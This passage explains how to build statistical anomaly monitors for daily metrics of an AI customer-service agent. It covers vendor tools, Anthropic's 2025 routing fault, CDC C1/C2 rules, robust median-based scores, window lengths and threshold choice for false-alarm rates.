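How to treat a missing value depends on the series. A missing value suggests a fault if the series normally reports all the time, but it is a good sign if the series reports only when an error occurs. AWS lets customers choose whether an alarm treats a missing value as bad, as good, as a reason to keep its current state, or as missing.

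### What three suppliers count

Companies that sell monitoring software for AI agents make these choices in different ways. Their product documentation describes what the software does but not how many faults it catches.

SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes separate baselines for individual users and, for some series, individual agents. The product compares a user's daily spending on AI models with that user's previous 90 days, and hourly tool calls with the same hour of the day over 60 days. It flags tool calls only when there are at least 30 in the hour, and the error rate only when there are at least 20 calls and 5 errors. Blocked calls have no baseline, and ten in an hour are enough for a flag, because the rules already forbid all of them. Another check counts how many different tools have been blocked, which distinguishes an agent that retries one forbidden tool from one that tries many.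 These comparisons flag only increases.

Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes a product that flags values too far above or below a 30-day average. It keeps a separate baseline for each combination of agent, version and place where the agent runs, so a fault in one deployment doesn't distort another's normal range. This also means a new version starts with little history. The product tracks six series, which are how often the agent runs, three measures of speed, and the amounts of text going in and out. None of them directly measures whether answers are correct. The product calculates anomalies only while someone is logged in, so it would be a poor choice for a company that wants alerts about overnight events.

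In its guidance on agent behaviour, AWS treats speed and error rates as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends also counting how often an agent chooses each tool, how often it hands work to people and how many tasks it completes. It advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data first. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* includes cost per completed task, which can reveal a failure that total cost hides. If the mail-order company keeps spending $40 a day while completed requests drop from 360 to 200, the cost of each completed request rises from 11 to 20 cents.

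The same guidance suggests simple multiples as starting points, such as a flag when tool calls reach three times their usual rate. That threshold would catch a runaway agent but miss the earlier example of 1,800 calls, which had a score of 10 but was only one and a half times the usual number.

### Faults that daily totals hide

Daily totals can't reveal every problem, however well the company chooses its series. If the AI system sends one customer's address to another, the day has perhaps one extra tool call among 1,200. Only a rule that checks each action, or a person who reads the message, can catch that mistake.

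Opposite changes can also cancel out in a total. Suppose 15 of the 40 daily handovers happen because order lookup fails and 25 because the customer is angry. An update then makes lookup fail more often and makes the system worse at recognising anger, so the counts become 35 and 5 but the total stays at 40. Counting handovers by reason would expose both faults.

A fault confined to a small group is the hardest to see. On August 5, 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how traffic was distributed made the error more common from August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of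 server.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each person sends many requests. If a steady 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted. Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to receive the follow-ups too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

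Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes caused a step in choosing the next word to return completely wrong results. Anthropic does not report what share of requests either fault affected.

Anthropic's checks missed the faults for several reasons. Its tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms and seemed to have no common cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's seemingly routine traffic change.

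At the mail-order company, 0.8 per cent is about three requests a day. Even if all three went to staff, handovers would rise from 40 to 43, a score of 0.5. Splitting the figures by server, software version or type of customer would help, provided each group has enough cases. Anthropic's remedy was to run more sensitive tests, and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such tests help most with widespread faults. If the mail-order company sent 50 test questions a day through a system that misroutes 0.8 per cent of requests, all 50 would be routed correctly on about two days in three.

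### A starting set for the mail-order company

Every additional series brings more false alarms, so the company begins with six. The monitor flags high and low values in all of them.

| Series | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Requests answered | Shows outages, repeat contacts and double counting; serves as the denominator for other series |
| Tool calls per request | Rises with loops and falls when the system skips lookups |
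| Share of requests with at least one failed tool call | Shows how many customers a broken tool affects |
| Share of requests handed to staff | Shows when the system can't cope, or has stopped asking for help |
| Share of 40 randomly chosen replies that staff correct | The only one of the six that measures directly whether replies are right |
| Total refunds in dollars | Shows unusual spending well below the fixed limit of $3,000 |

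The random sample gives the company a chance to notice the wrong refund period. If staff normally correct 2 of the 40 replies and a tenth of customers ask about refunds, the fault raises the number of corrections to about 6. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the day scores 2.9, just short of the threshold, so the company might need a second day to catch the fault.

The program also records cost per completed request and the reason for each handover, but only for staff to consult after a flag. Blocked calls and complaints are too few for a useful daily score, and staff read each one.

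## Computing the day's score: window, gap, centre and spread

The score of 3.1 for Monday's 431 requests came from C1, the simplest of the CDC's rules, which compares each day with the seven days before it. The C2 variant skips the two days just before the day being scored and uses the seven before those. Both are still in use. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* applied them to weekly clinic visits in Brazil. It limited the windows to 8 and 12 weeks because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the older records.

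The program takes the same steps for either rule:

1. At midnight, record the day's value, or mark the day as missing if its closing record hasn't arrived.
2. Skip the gap, meaning the days just before the current one that stay out of the window. C1 has no gap, and C2 has a gap of two days.
3. Take the seven values before the gap and calculate their mean and standard deviation.
4. Subtract the mean from the day's value and divide by the standard deviation.
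5. Notify a person if the result is beyond the threshold.
6. At the next midnight, move the gap and the window forward by one day.

If xₜ is the value on day t, the formulas are

C1 mean = (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂ + … + xₜ₋₇) / 7

C2 mean = (xₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₄ + … + xₜ₋₉) / 7

standard deviation = √(sum of the seven squared distances from the mean / 6)

score = (xₜ − mean) / standard deviation

### Why leave a gap

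The gap matters when trouble builds over several days. Suppose the company answers 400 requests every day and, over one week, hands 44, 36, 40, 48, 38, 30 and 44 of them to staff, which gives a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6. Order lookup then begins to fail for more and more customers, and handovers rise to 50, 56 and 62 on the next three days. C1 scores those days 1.7, 2.2 and 2.1, so it never flags the rise. By the third day, its window includes the 50 and the 56, which have raised the mean to 43.7 and the standard deviation to 8.6. C2 still uses the original week on that day, so its score is (62 − 40) / 6 = 3.7.

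In the simulations by Hutwagner and colleagues, C2 found 71 per cent of the artificial outbreaks, against 60 per cent for C1. Both rules left 97.2 per cent of days unflagged on series without outbreaks, so C2 didn't find more simply by flagging more freely. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, tried the rules on almost 14 years of real reports from Western Australia, in which two epidemiologists had identified 15 outbreaks. With each rule adjusted to raise a false alarm on about one day in 200, both found eight of the outbreaks. C2 found five of them on the first day and C1 found two. Fifteen outbreaks is a small sample, but C2 again did better than C1.

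Noufaily and colleagues found the opposite. On days without an outbreak, C1 raised no alarm 92 per cent of the time and C2 only 83 per cent. This is probably because they gave both rules running seven-day totals instead of daily counts. Today's total shares six of its seven days with yesterday's but only four with the total from three days ago, so the gap removes the values most similar to today's. A company that smooths its figures before scoring them should therefore not expect the usual benefit from a gap.

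### A window that includes the current day

The window has to end before the day the program is scoring. Many ready-made functions for rolling averages include the current row, so this is easy to get wrong. If the program made this error on Monday, its seven days would run from Tuesday to Monday, with a mean of 405.6 and a standard deviation of 14.6, and Monday's 431 requests would score 1.7 instead of 3.1.

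A bigger number hardly helps. If 4,000 requests had arrived on Monday, the score would have been 2.27, and no number of requests could take it higher. To see why, suppose that the other n − 1 days in a window of n days all have the same value and that the current day is higher by an amount d. The current day raises the mean by d/n, so its own distance from the mean is d(n − 1)/n. The squared distances of all n days add up to

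(n − 1) × (d/n)² + (d(n − 1)/n)² = d²(n − 1)/n

Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of d/√n. The score is then

(d(n − 1)/n) / (d/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

The d cancels because the current day increases the standard deviation in proportion to its own distance. Any variation among the other days lowers the score further. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) credit this limit to Shiffler in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*.

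| Days in the window, including the current one | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 28 | 5.10 |

A threshold of 3 therefore never produces a flag with a window of ten days or fewer. With eleven days a flag is possible, but the current day would have to lie about 31 standard deviations above the mean of the other ten. With 28 days the error is harder to notice because the monitor does raise flags, but only for days whose correct score is about 3.8 or higher. Entering an absurd value by hand exposes the error when the window is short, but when it is long somebody has to check which dates the window includes.

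Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five measurements of a length, one misrecorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The wrong value scores 1.79, the highest score possible with five values, so it falls below the common threshold of 2.5.

### One extreme day in the window

A window in the right place can still contain a bad day. Suppose the company uses a 28-day window in which requests normally average 400 with a standard deviation of 10. A delivery strike then brings 500 requests in one day, ten standard deviations above the mean. The monitor flags the day, but the 500 enters the window and stays there for four weeks. The 27 ordinary days contribute about 26 × 10² = 2,600 to the sum of squared distances, and the strike contributes 100² × 27/28 = 9,643. The new standard deviation is

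√((2,600 + 9,643) / 27) = 21.3

The standard deviation is now 2.1 times its true value, and the mean has risen to 403.6. If a fault brings 450 requests two weeks later, five true standard deviations above normal, the score is only (450 − 403.6) / 21.3 = 2.2. The monitor misses the fault because the earlier strike is still in the window, an effect statisticians call masking. Until the 500 leaves the window, the monitor flags a day only if requests reach 468 or fall below 340. In a seven-day window the same 450 would score 0.9, although the masking would end after a week.

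The usual remedy is to replace the mean and the standard deviation with measures that one extreme value can't move far. The centre becomes the median, the middle value when the days are in order of size, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. For the spread, the program takes each day's distance from the median, ignores the sign and finds the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For data with the bell shape of the normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation:

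score = (day's value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The strike now makes little difference to the score for 450 requests.

| | Before the strike enters the window | With the strike in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 400 | 403.6 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 21.3 |
| Score of 450 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Median | 400 | about 400.5 |
| 1.4826 × MAD | 10 | about 10.4 |
| Score of 450 | 5.0 | about 4.8 |

Several extreme days can also keep one another from being flagged. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two high values, 8.2 and 8.3. Both high values score below 2 when scored with the mean and standard deviation of the whole set, but about 26 with the median and the MAD.

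Rousseeuw and Hubert compare measures of centre and spread by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can move the result arbitrarily far. A single value is enough for the mean or the standard deviation, whereas the median and the MAD hold until about half the values are bad. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) uses the median and the MAD for this reason. Neither measure offers protection once bad values fill most of the window. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026), which applies median-based scores to electrical faults, warns that its reference may be biased if the initial stretch of data is short or already disturbed.

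### What the median costs on ordinary days

The median and the MAD protect against masking, but they make the score less steady when the window contains only ordinary days, because they estimate the centre and spread less precisely than the mean and standard deviation. With 28 ordinary days from a normal distribution, the standard deviation is typically off by about 14 per cent and the scaled MAD by about 22 per cent. Underestimating the spread leads to false alarms, and overestimating it leads to missed faults.

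This drawback is greatest in short windows. In the original seven-day example, the median is 400 and the MAD is 8, so the 431 requests score 2.6 instead of 3.1 and the monitor no longer flags them. In simulations with clean normal data, Iglewicz and Hoaglin needed a cutoff of 3.60 with 40 values, and 4.19 with 10, to hold false labels to 5 per cent. Scores based on the mean also need a higher threshold in a short window, a correction to make when choosing the threshold.

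The MAD can also be zero. Suppose staff correct 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 replies in the daily sample of 40. More than half of the days equal the median, so the median distance from it is 0 and the program can't divide by it. The electrical-fault method adds a tiny constant to the spread, which prevents the error but would give a day with 3 corrections an enormous score, so counts this small need a sensible minimum for the spread.

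One compromise between the two approaches is Farrington Flexible, a method tested by Noufaily and colleagues that keeps unusual past values in the reference but gives them less weight. A company could also keep the mean and standard deviation and have somebody remove days with a known cause, such as the strike, though this works only as long as somebody remembers to do it.

### Four changes tested on hospital data

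Tokars and colleagues provide the best evidence on which details matter. They began with C2 and tested four changes: a longer window, a higher minimum for the standard deviation, an adjustment for total visits, and separate references for weekdays and weekends. Their first dataset covered more than three years at 308 US military facilities, mostly outpatient clinics, and their second covered just under two years at the emergency departments of 340 hospitals. In both, a typical series counted visits for one group of symptoms at one facility and averaged about eight a day. The military facilities received 16 to 21 per cent of the week's visits on each weekday and only 3 or 4 per cent on each weekend day, while the emergency departments were about equally busy all week.

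A method can always find more outbreaks by flagging more days, so the researchers fixed the share of flagged days at 1 per cent. For each method, dataset and size of series, they set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of days exceeded. They then added extra visits to each day in turn and counted how often its score crossed the threshold. The table shows the share of days detected as they added changes one by one.

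| Method, with each change added to those above | Military facilities | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| C2 with daily counts, a seven-day window and a minimum standard deviation of 0.2 | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| Adjustment for total visits | 43.9% | 39.1% |
| Minimum standard deviation of 1.0 | 70.8% | 53.6% |
| Window of 28 days | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| Separate weekday and weekend references | 82.0% | 62.1% |

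The minimum standard deviation made the largest difference. When a symptom is rare, seven days can pass without a case, giving a calculated standard deviation of 0. With a minimum of 0.2, a day with a single patient then scores 5. Such trivial alerts take up much of the permitted 1 per cent, so the threshold has to be higher for every other series of similar size. With a minimum of 1.0, the same day scores 1, the threshold can be lower, and the method detects more of the moderate increases.

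A longer window helped because it made the standard deviation more stable, though it did not make the expected value more accurate. In one emergency department's record of fever cases, the number of patients needed for an alert varied widely over two months with the 7-day window but stayed fairly stable under the improved method. Extending the window from 7 to 14 days raised detection in the military data from 70.8 to 76.8 per cent, and extending it to 28 days added only 2.6 percentage points more. Watkins and colleagues also found 28 days better than 7 for a different method, which adds up deviations over successive days. That method detected all 15 outbreaks with a 28-day window, 13 with 7 days and 14 with 56 days.

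To adjust for total visits, Tokars and colleagues calculated what share of all visits a symptom accounted for during the window and applied that share to the current day's total. Take the week in which the mail-order company handed 280 of its 2,800 requests to staff. If a sale then brings 600 requests, the expected number of handovers is

600 × 280 / 2,800 = 60

If staff receive 66, the day is 6 above expectation. The unadjusted calculation would put it 26 above the mean and give a C2 score of 4.3. The researchers measured spread as the average distance between actual and expected counts during the window, which is 4.6 here, so the adjusted score is 1.3. For normal data, an average distance is about four fifths of a standard deviation. Scores based on it are therefore about a quarter higher than scores based on the standard deviation, and a threshold of 3 corresponds to only about 2.4 standard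 deviations.

The benefit of each change depends on which others are already in place. The adjustment for total visits added 3.3 points in the military data at first, but 18.5 points once the minimum standard deviation was 1.0. Separate weekend references added 12.6 points with a seven-day window of plain counts, but only 2.6 points with the 28-day window and the adjustment. Total visits also fall at weekends, so the adjustment had already removed most of the weekly cycle.

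These figures probably overstate what the company can gain. In *Performance Characteristics of Control Chart Detection Methods*, Xing, Burkom and colleagues reported a provisional analysis of data from the same surveillance system, leaving out days on which any method gave a standard deviation below 0.5. Detection then rose by only 16 percentage points in the military data, from 49.2 to 65.2 per cent, and by 9 points in the emergency department data. Much of the improvement in the later study therefore seems to have come from fixing a problem with scores for very small counts. That problem affects a series of two corrections a day but not one of 400 requests a day.

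The tests also used artificial increases that lasted a single day. The real data may have contained genuine outbreaks, so 1 per cent is the rate of all alerts rather than false ones. The benefit also depends on the size of the disturbance. In emergency-department series averaging four to six visits a day, the first three changes in the table, without the separate weekend references, together raised detection of ten extra visits from 49.8 to 85.3 per cent. They made little difference where the original method detected nearly all the increases or almost none.

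### Weekly cycles

Separate weekday and weekend references help only if the series has a weekly cycle. The emergency department data had no such cycle, and separate references reduced detection from 64.8 to 62.1 per cent because the comparison days were older. Seven weekend days span more than three weeks, and 28 would span 14 weeks. Tokars and colleagues used no data more than 56 days old, so their longest weekend reference contained only about 16 days.

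Mixing weekdays and weekends in one window is much worse when the weekly cycle is strong. On the website with 1,000 sessions on weekdays and 600 at weekends, a Tuesday with 600 sessions scored only −1.5. Compared with weekdays alone, the same Tuesday would score −10 if their standard deviation were 40. Public holidays usually belong with the weekends. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* groups days this way, with a seven-day window and a two-day gap for each group, and replaces any standard deviation below 1 with 1.

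Two groups aren't enough if the weekdays differ from each other. Noufaily and colleagues describe English family-doctor services with one peak around Monday and a smaller one around Friday. Suppose a company usually receives 500 requests on Mondays and 400 on other weekdays. In a reference of 20 weekdays, the Mondays raise the standard deviation from 10 to about 42, and a Tuesday with 500 requests scores only 1.9. Comparing each Monday with the last four Mondays avoids this problem, but a standard deviation from four values is typically off by about 40 per cent. It is better to divide every Monday's count by 1.25, its usual ratio to the other weekdays, and then score all the weekdays together. The company needs a few months of records to estimate the ratio and should check occasionally that it still holds.

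### Scores based on rank

A program can rank the current day among past days instead of calculating a spread. It counts how many of the previous 28 days had a value at least as high, and if there were none, the day is a 28-day record. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful for costs and refunds, where a few very large values are normal. The resulting notice is also easy to understand.

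The weakness is that records are common. If nothing has changed and the days don't depend on each other, the current day is equally likely to take any of the 29 places in the order, so it has a 1 in 29 chance, or 3.4 per cent, of being the highest. A monitor that flags record highs will raise a false alarm about once a month, or about every two weeks if it also flags record lows. No stricter rule is possible with 28 past days, because there is no rank beyond the highest. To flag ordinary days only 1 per cent of the time, the company would need 99 past days for highs alone or 199 for both directions.

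Rank also doesn't reflect how far a value is from the others. If the previous record is 416 requests, 417 and 4,170 both rank first. Masking is still a problem, because for four weeks after the strike no day with fewer than 500 requests can set a record. Series with few possible values also produce many ties. For these reasons, rank works better as a detail in the notice ("highest in 28 days") than as the trigger for sending it.

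For a series with occasional large values, the company can instead take logarithms before calculating the score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that ordinary values from a skewed distribution can look like outliers to anyone who assumes a normal distribution. On a logarithmic scale, refunds of $1,800 and $450 are equally far from $900, because the first is double that amount and the second is half. The program has to treat days with no refunds separately, because zero has no logarithm.

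### A default and its exceptions

For most daily series, a reasonable default is a 28-day window with a two-day gap, the median as the centre and the scaled MAD as the spread, with a minimum below which the spread can't fall:

score = (xₜ − median of xₜ₋₃ to xₜ₋₃₀) / (the larger of 1.4826 × MAD and the minimum spread)

The hospital data support the window length and the minimum. The case for the median is weaker, because Tokars and colleagues tested only scores centred on averages. The argument for the median is based on the arithmetic of masking and on the assumption that probably nobody will remove unusual days with known causes from the window by hand. If somebody does, the mean and standard deviation are better because they are more precise.

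The minimum spread differs from series to series. For a share, the company can use the variation expected from chance alone, calculated in the same way as for the failure rate of tool calls. If the system hands over 10 per cent of 400 requests, that variation is 1.5 percentage points. For a total, the company can divide the smallest change worth investigating by the threshold. If that change is 15 requests and the threshold is 3, the minimum spread is 5 requests.

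A new operation can't fill this window for a month, but it can start with C1 after seven days, switch to C2 after nine and lengthen the window as records accumulate. The mean and standard deviation work better for the first three weeks or so, while the MAD is still very unsteady. If volume is growing quickly, the company might keep the window at 14 days, because older values would make every new day look high.

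The company should look at the data before changing the program to handle weekly cycles. It should first convert counts to shares where that makes sense, since this may remove the cycle, and separate weekdays from weekends only if a clear difference remains. The company's own requests arrive at the same rate all week, so it keeps a single reference for them. If fewer staff work at weekends and the daily sample used to calculate the share of corrected replies shrinks from 40 to 10, the minimum spread for that share has to rise from 3.4 to 6.9 percentage points on those days, given that staff normally correct 5 per cent.

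## Setting the threshold for one series

The mail-order company has so far flagged any day with a score beyond 3. The rule's false alarm rate depends on the length of the window, the distribution of the data and whether one day resembles the next.

### One ordinary day in 370

Suppose that daily requests follow a normal distribution and that the company knows the true mean, 400, and the true standard deviation, 10. An ordinary day then has a 0.27 per cent chance of landing more than three standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, which gives a false-alarm rate of about one day in 370.

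Engineers usually express this as an average run length, the mean number of days until the first flag, given either that nothing has changed or that a stated change has occurred. If each ordinary day has the same probability p of a flag, independently of the others, the average run length L follows from a short argument. The monitor always uses up one day, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started:

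L = 1 + (1 − p) × L, so L = 1/p = 1/0.0027 = 370

The average run length after a change measures how slowly the monitor reacts. *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts* (Quesenberry, 1992) gives the values for known limits at three standard deviations. On average, a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes 44 days to flag, a shift of two takes 6.3 days and a shift of three takes 2. Ten extra requests a day could go unnoticed for six weeks, and by then they would be part of a trailing window's baseline.

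Even if the first false alarm takes 370 days on average, it comes within 257 days half the time and within 30 days about 8 per cent of the time.

### Why a trailing window raises more false alarms

The company doesn't know the true mean and standard deviation. It estimates both from the window, and each estimate adds error to the score.

If σ² is the variance of a single day, the mean of n independent days has a variance of σ²/n. The distance between the current day and that mean therefore has a variance of σ² + σ²/n, or σ²(1 + 1/n). The program then divides by a standard deviation that is sometimes too small, which produces large scores on ordinary days. For normal data, the score divided by √(1 + 1/n) follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. So

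false-alarm rate = probability that a t value with n − 1 degrees of freedom is beyond threshold / √(1 + 1/n)

With a seven-day window, √(8/7) is 1.069, and a threshold of 3 becomes 3 / 1.069 = 2.81. A t value with six degrees of freedom falls beyond 2.81 in either direction 3.1 per cent of the time.

| Reference | False-alarm rate at a threshold of 3 | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
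| Known mean and standard deviation | 0.27% | 370 |
| 28-day window | 0.7% | 153 |
| 14-day window | 1.2% | 80 |
| 7-day window | 3.1% | 32 |

A gap doesn't change any of these figures if the days are independent. Monday's 431 requests gave a score of 3.1. Under the normal distribution, a score at least that far from zero would occur one day in 517, but with a seven-day window it occurs on about one ordinary day in 37.

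The simulations by Hutwagner and colleagues also produced more flags than the normal distribution predicts. Both CDC rules, which react only to increases, flagged 2.8 per cent of days in series without outbreaks. For increases alone, the normal distribution predicts 0.13 per cent and the t distribution 1.5 per cent. The shape of the simulated counts probably explains the remaining difference.

The error grows with the threshold, as Neo4j's three grades on a 14-day window illustrate.

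| Grade | Rate by the normal distribution | Rate by the t distribution, 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or higher (2.0) | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Warning or higher (2.5) | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Critical (3.5) | 0.05% | 0.5% |

For independent, normal data without a weekly cycle, a "critical" day would occur by chance about once in 200 days, not once in 2,150.

AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for AI agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. This sensibly keeps the reference current, but a company that shortens its window from 28 days to 7 and leaves the threshold at 3 will get nearly five times as many false alarms.

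### Thresholds for a chosen rate

The same formula, run backwards, gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate:

threshold = √(1 + 1/n) × the t value that ordinary days exceed at the chosen rate

| Window | One false alarm a month (3.3%) | One in 100 days (1%) | One a year (0.27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.94 | 3.96 | 5.24 |
| 14 days | 2.46 | 3.12 | 3.82 |
| 28 days | 2.28 | 2.82 | 3.36 |
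| Known mean and standard deviation | 2.13 | 2.58 | 3.00 |

Gangnon and Bellazzini, in *Choice of Baseline Period for Limited Baseline Aberration Detection Methods* (2008), tested thresholds of this kind on two year-long series of daily counts from the emergency department of the University of Wisconsin's hospital: influenza diagnoses, which averaged 6.0 a day, and fevers, which averaged 2.3. They took the square root of each count to bring the data closer to a normal distribution. They flagged only increases, so for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent the formula gives thresholds of 2.08 with a 7-day baseline, 1.83 with 14 days and 1.73 with 28.

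To measure false alarms, they generated 10,000 independent daily counts with the same averages as the hospital's. Some came from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, and some from the negative binomial, which allows more variation. To measure detection, they added extra cases, five on average, to the simulated days and to the last 333 days of the real series. Each cell in the table gives the share of days flagged without the extra cases, then the share flagged with them.

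| Series | 7-day window | 14-day window | 28-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 2.3 | 3.4% / 54.1% | 3.1% / 62.6% | 2.7% / 66.5% |
| Negative binomial, mean 2.3 | 3.3% / 44.3% | 3.1% / 51.4% | 3.2% / 55.3% |
| Real fever counts | 3.6% / 49.3% | 3.9% / 56.1% | 2.7% / 59.1% |
| Poisson, mean 6.0 | 4.2% / 41.3% | 4.2% / 47.6% | 4.2% / 50.2% |
| Negative binomial, mean 6.0 | 4.7% / 30.0% | 4.6% / 34.1% | 4.4% / 36.6% |
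| Real influenza counts | 4.5% / 37.1% | 2.4% / 43.0% | 2.7% / 46.3% |

The correction kept the false-alarm rate below the nominal 5 per cent in every simulated series. In the two real series, some flags raised when no cases had been added may have been genuine outbreaks, so those figures may overstate the false-alarm rate.

Extending the window from 7 to 28 days raised detection by 7 to 12 percentage points, and about two thirds of the gain came from the increase from 7 to 14 days. This agrees with what Tokars and colleagues found in a much larger set of hospital data.

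A nominal rate of 5 per cent is loose for most companies, since it allows one or two false alarms a month in a single series. Window length matters more at stricter rates. For a two-sided rate of 1 per cent, the threshold falls from 3.96 with a 7-day window to 2.82 with a 28-day window. If a fault brings the mail-order company 30 extra requests, or three true standard deviations, the monitor catches it on the first day about 30 per cent of the time with the shorter window and about 57 per cent with the longer one.

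### Calm weeks and unlucky samples

The rates above are averages over all possible windows, and the rate for a single window can be very different. Suppose again that the true standard deviation is 10. About one week in ten has a calculated standard deviation of 6 or less. A threshold of 3 then flags any day more than 18 requests from the mean, which happens on about 7 per cent of ordinary days even if the mean is exactly right. About one week in ten also has a calculated standard deviation above 13, and for the next day or so the monitor flags nothing within about 40 requests of the mean. With 28-day windows, the false-alarm rate still ranges from about 1.4 to 0.05 per cent, even leaving out the one window in ten at each extreme.

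A minimum spread reduces false alarms after calm windows. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, does something similar in its product usage alerts. The most sensitive setting places the bounds at 2 standard deviations but keeps the band at least 2 per cent wide.

Quality engineers have studied the problem for charts whose limits are calculated from one set of reference data and then stay fixed. A common recommendation was to collect 20 to 30 samples of five measurements each. Quesenberry showed that with 30 such samples, any one point has a 0.38 per cent chance of a false alarm instead of 0.27. The average run length also rises, from 370 to 403, which seems contradictory.

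This happens because the averages are taken over different users. Suppose two companies' samples happen to give false-alarm rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Their average rate is 0.55 per cent, which suggests a false alarm every 182 days. But their average run lengths are 100 and 1,000 days, so the mean is 550 days, far longer than the first company can expect between false alarms.

Charts of single daily values, such as the mail-order company's, need more data than charts of averages. Quesenberry found that charts set from 100 reference values had an average run length of 574 and a standard deviation of 1,218. Both figures are about 370 when the true parameters are known. Many runs were short and a few were extremely long. He recommended at least 300 values, which is ten months of daily figures.

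Even with that number, an individual user's average run length can be far from the intended one. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that no realistic amount of reference data is enough to be confident of getting close. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) therefore favours a stricter way of choosing the threshold. The user sets a minimum average run length and accepts only a small chance, such as 10 per cent, of falling below it, instead of aiming for the right rate on average. For a fixed reference of 28 normal values and a minimum of 370 days, a standard approximation puts the threshold at about 3.7 instead of 3.36.

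Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, considers that rule too conservative, because the wider limits delay detection. He also shows why the overall average run length is a poor target, using published results for charts designed to detect an increase in variability. All the charts were set to an average run length of 370 without a change. Those based on only 10 reference samples detected a 20 per cent increase in the standard deviation after 13.1 points on average, while those using the true value needed 22.6. The charts with less information were faster only because a few extremely long runs without a false alarm had raised their average, which allowed much tighter limits but also led to more early false alarms.

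His alternative is to choose the probability of a false alarm within a planned period, which is also easier to explain to the people who will receive the flags. For example, a rate of 1 per cent a day means about a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent and the rate is accurate.

The average rate is a more reasonable target for a trailing window than for a fixed reference, because an unlucky sample leaves the window after a few weeks. In a fixed reference, the sample stays until somebody replaces the reference, so the stricter rule of Does and colleagues is worth using there despite its drawbacks. False alarms from a trailing window still tend to bunch together. With a two-day gap, three successive days are compared with nearly the same calm week, so one false alarm makes another more likely.

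### Skewed costs and occasional outliers

All these calculations assume a normal distribution, and many daily figures don't have one. Costs and refunds are often skewed, with many modest days and a few very expensive ones. The exponential distribution is a simple example in which the mean equals the standard deviation. A score of 3 then corresponds to four times the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is

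e⁻⁴ = 0.0183, or one day in 54.6

No day can score below −1, so all the false alarms are on the high side. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, the documentation of a statistics program, reports the same run length and 6.8 times as many false alarms as with normal data. These figures already use the true mean and standard deviation, so more reference data would not help. The extra false alarms occur because the threshold is based on the wrong distribution shape.

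A logarithm or other transformation often removes skewness but not outliers. Suppose that 95 per cent of days follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 5 per cent have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5. The overall standard deviation is 1.48, and a threshold of 3 times that flags 1.9 per cent of days, or one in 54. Almost all of them are from the volatile 5 per cent. Whether they count as false alarms depends on what makes those days volatile. If the cause is a weekly batch of business orders, it is better to record those orders as a separate series.

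In 1999, Borror, Montgomery and Runger proposed a different chart as a remedy for non-normal data. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, replaces the day's value with a running average that gives the most weight to recent days:

new average = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × previous average

With a small λ, each result averages many days, and averages tend to be closer to a normal distribution than single values are. A suitable design has been shown to keep the average run length reasonably close to 370 for both skewed and heavy-tailed data.

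Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti (2011), in *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations*, tested the same three designs on 16 distributions, with 200,000 simulated runs for each combination. With λ at 0.05, the run lengths stayed close to their values for normal data for most distributions, but for the mixture with 5 per cent of volatile days, the average fell to 281 and the median to 196. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, false alarms also became more frequent for skewed and heavy-tailed data. They conclude convincingly that users shouldn't assume the chart works for every distribution.

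The most robust design is also poor at flagging single unusual days. At λ = 0.05, its limits lie 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, and each day moves the running average by only a twentieth of the distance between them. If the running average starts at the mean, a single day has to be about eight standard deviations away to raise a flag, which is 80 extra requests for the mail-order company.

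Datadog's basic anomaly detection handles awkward distributions by using rolling quantiles, values that a given share of recent data falls below, instead of standard deviations. Like ranking, this method needs a long record. A false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent requires more than a year of ordinary days.

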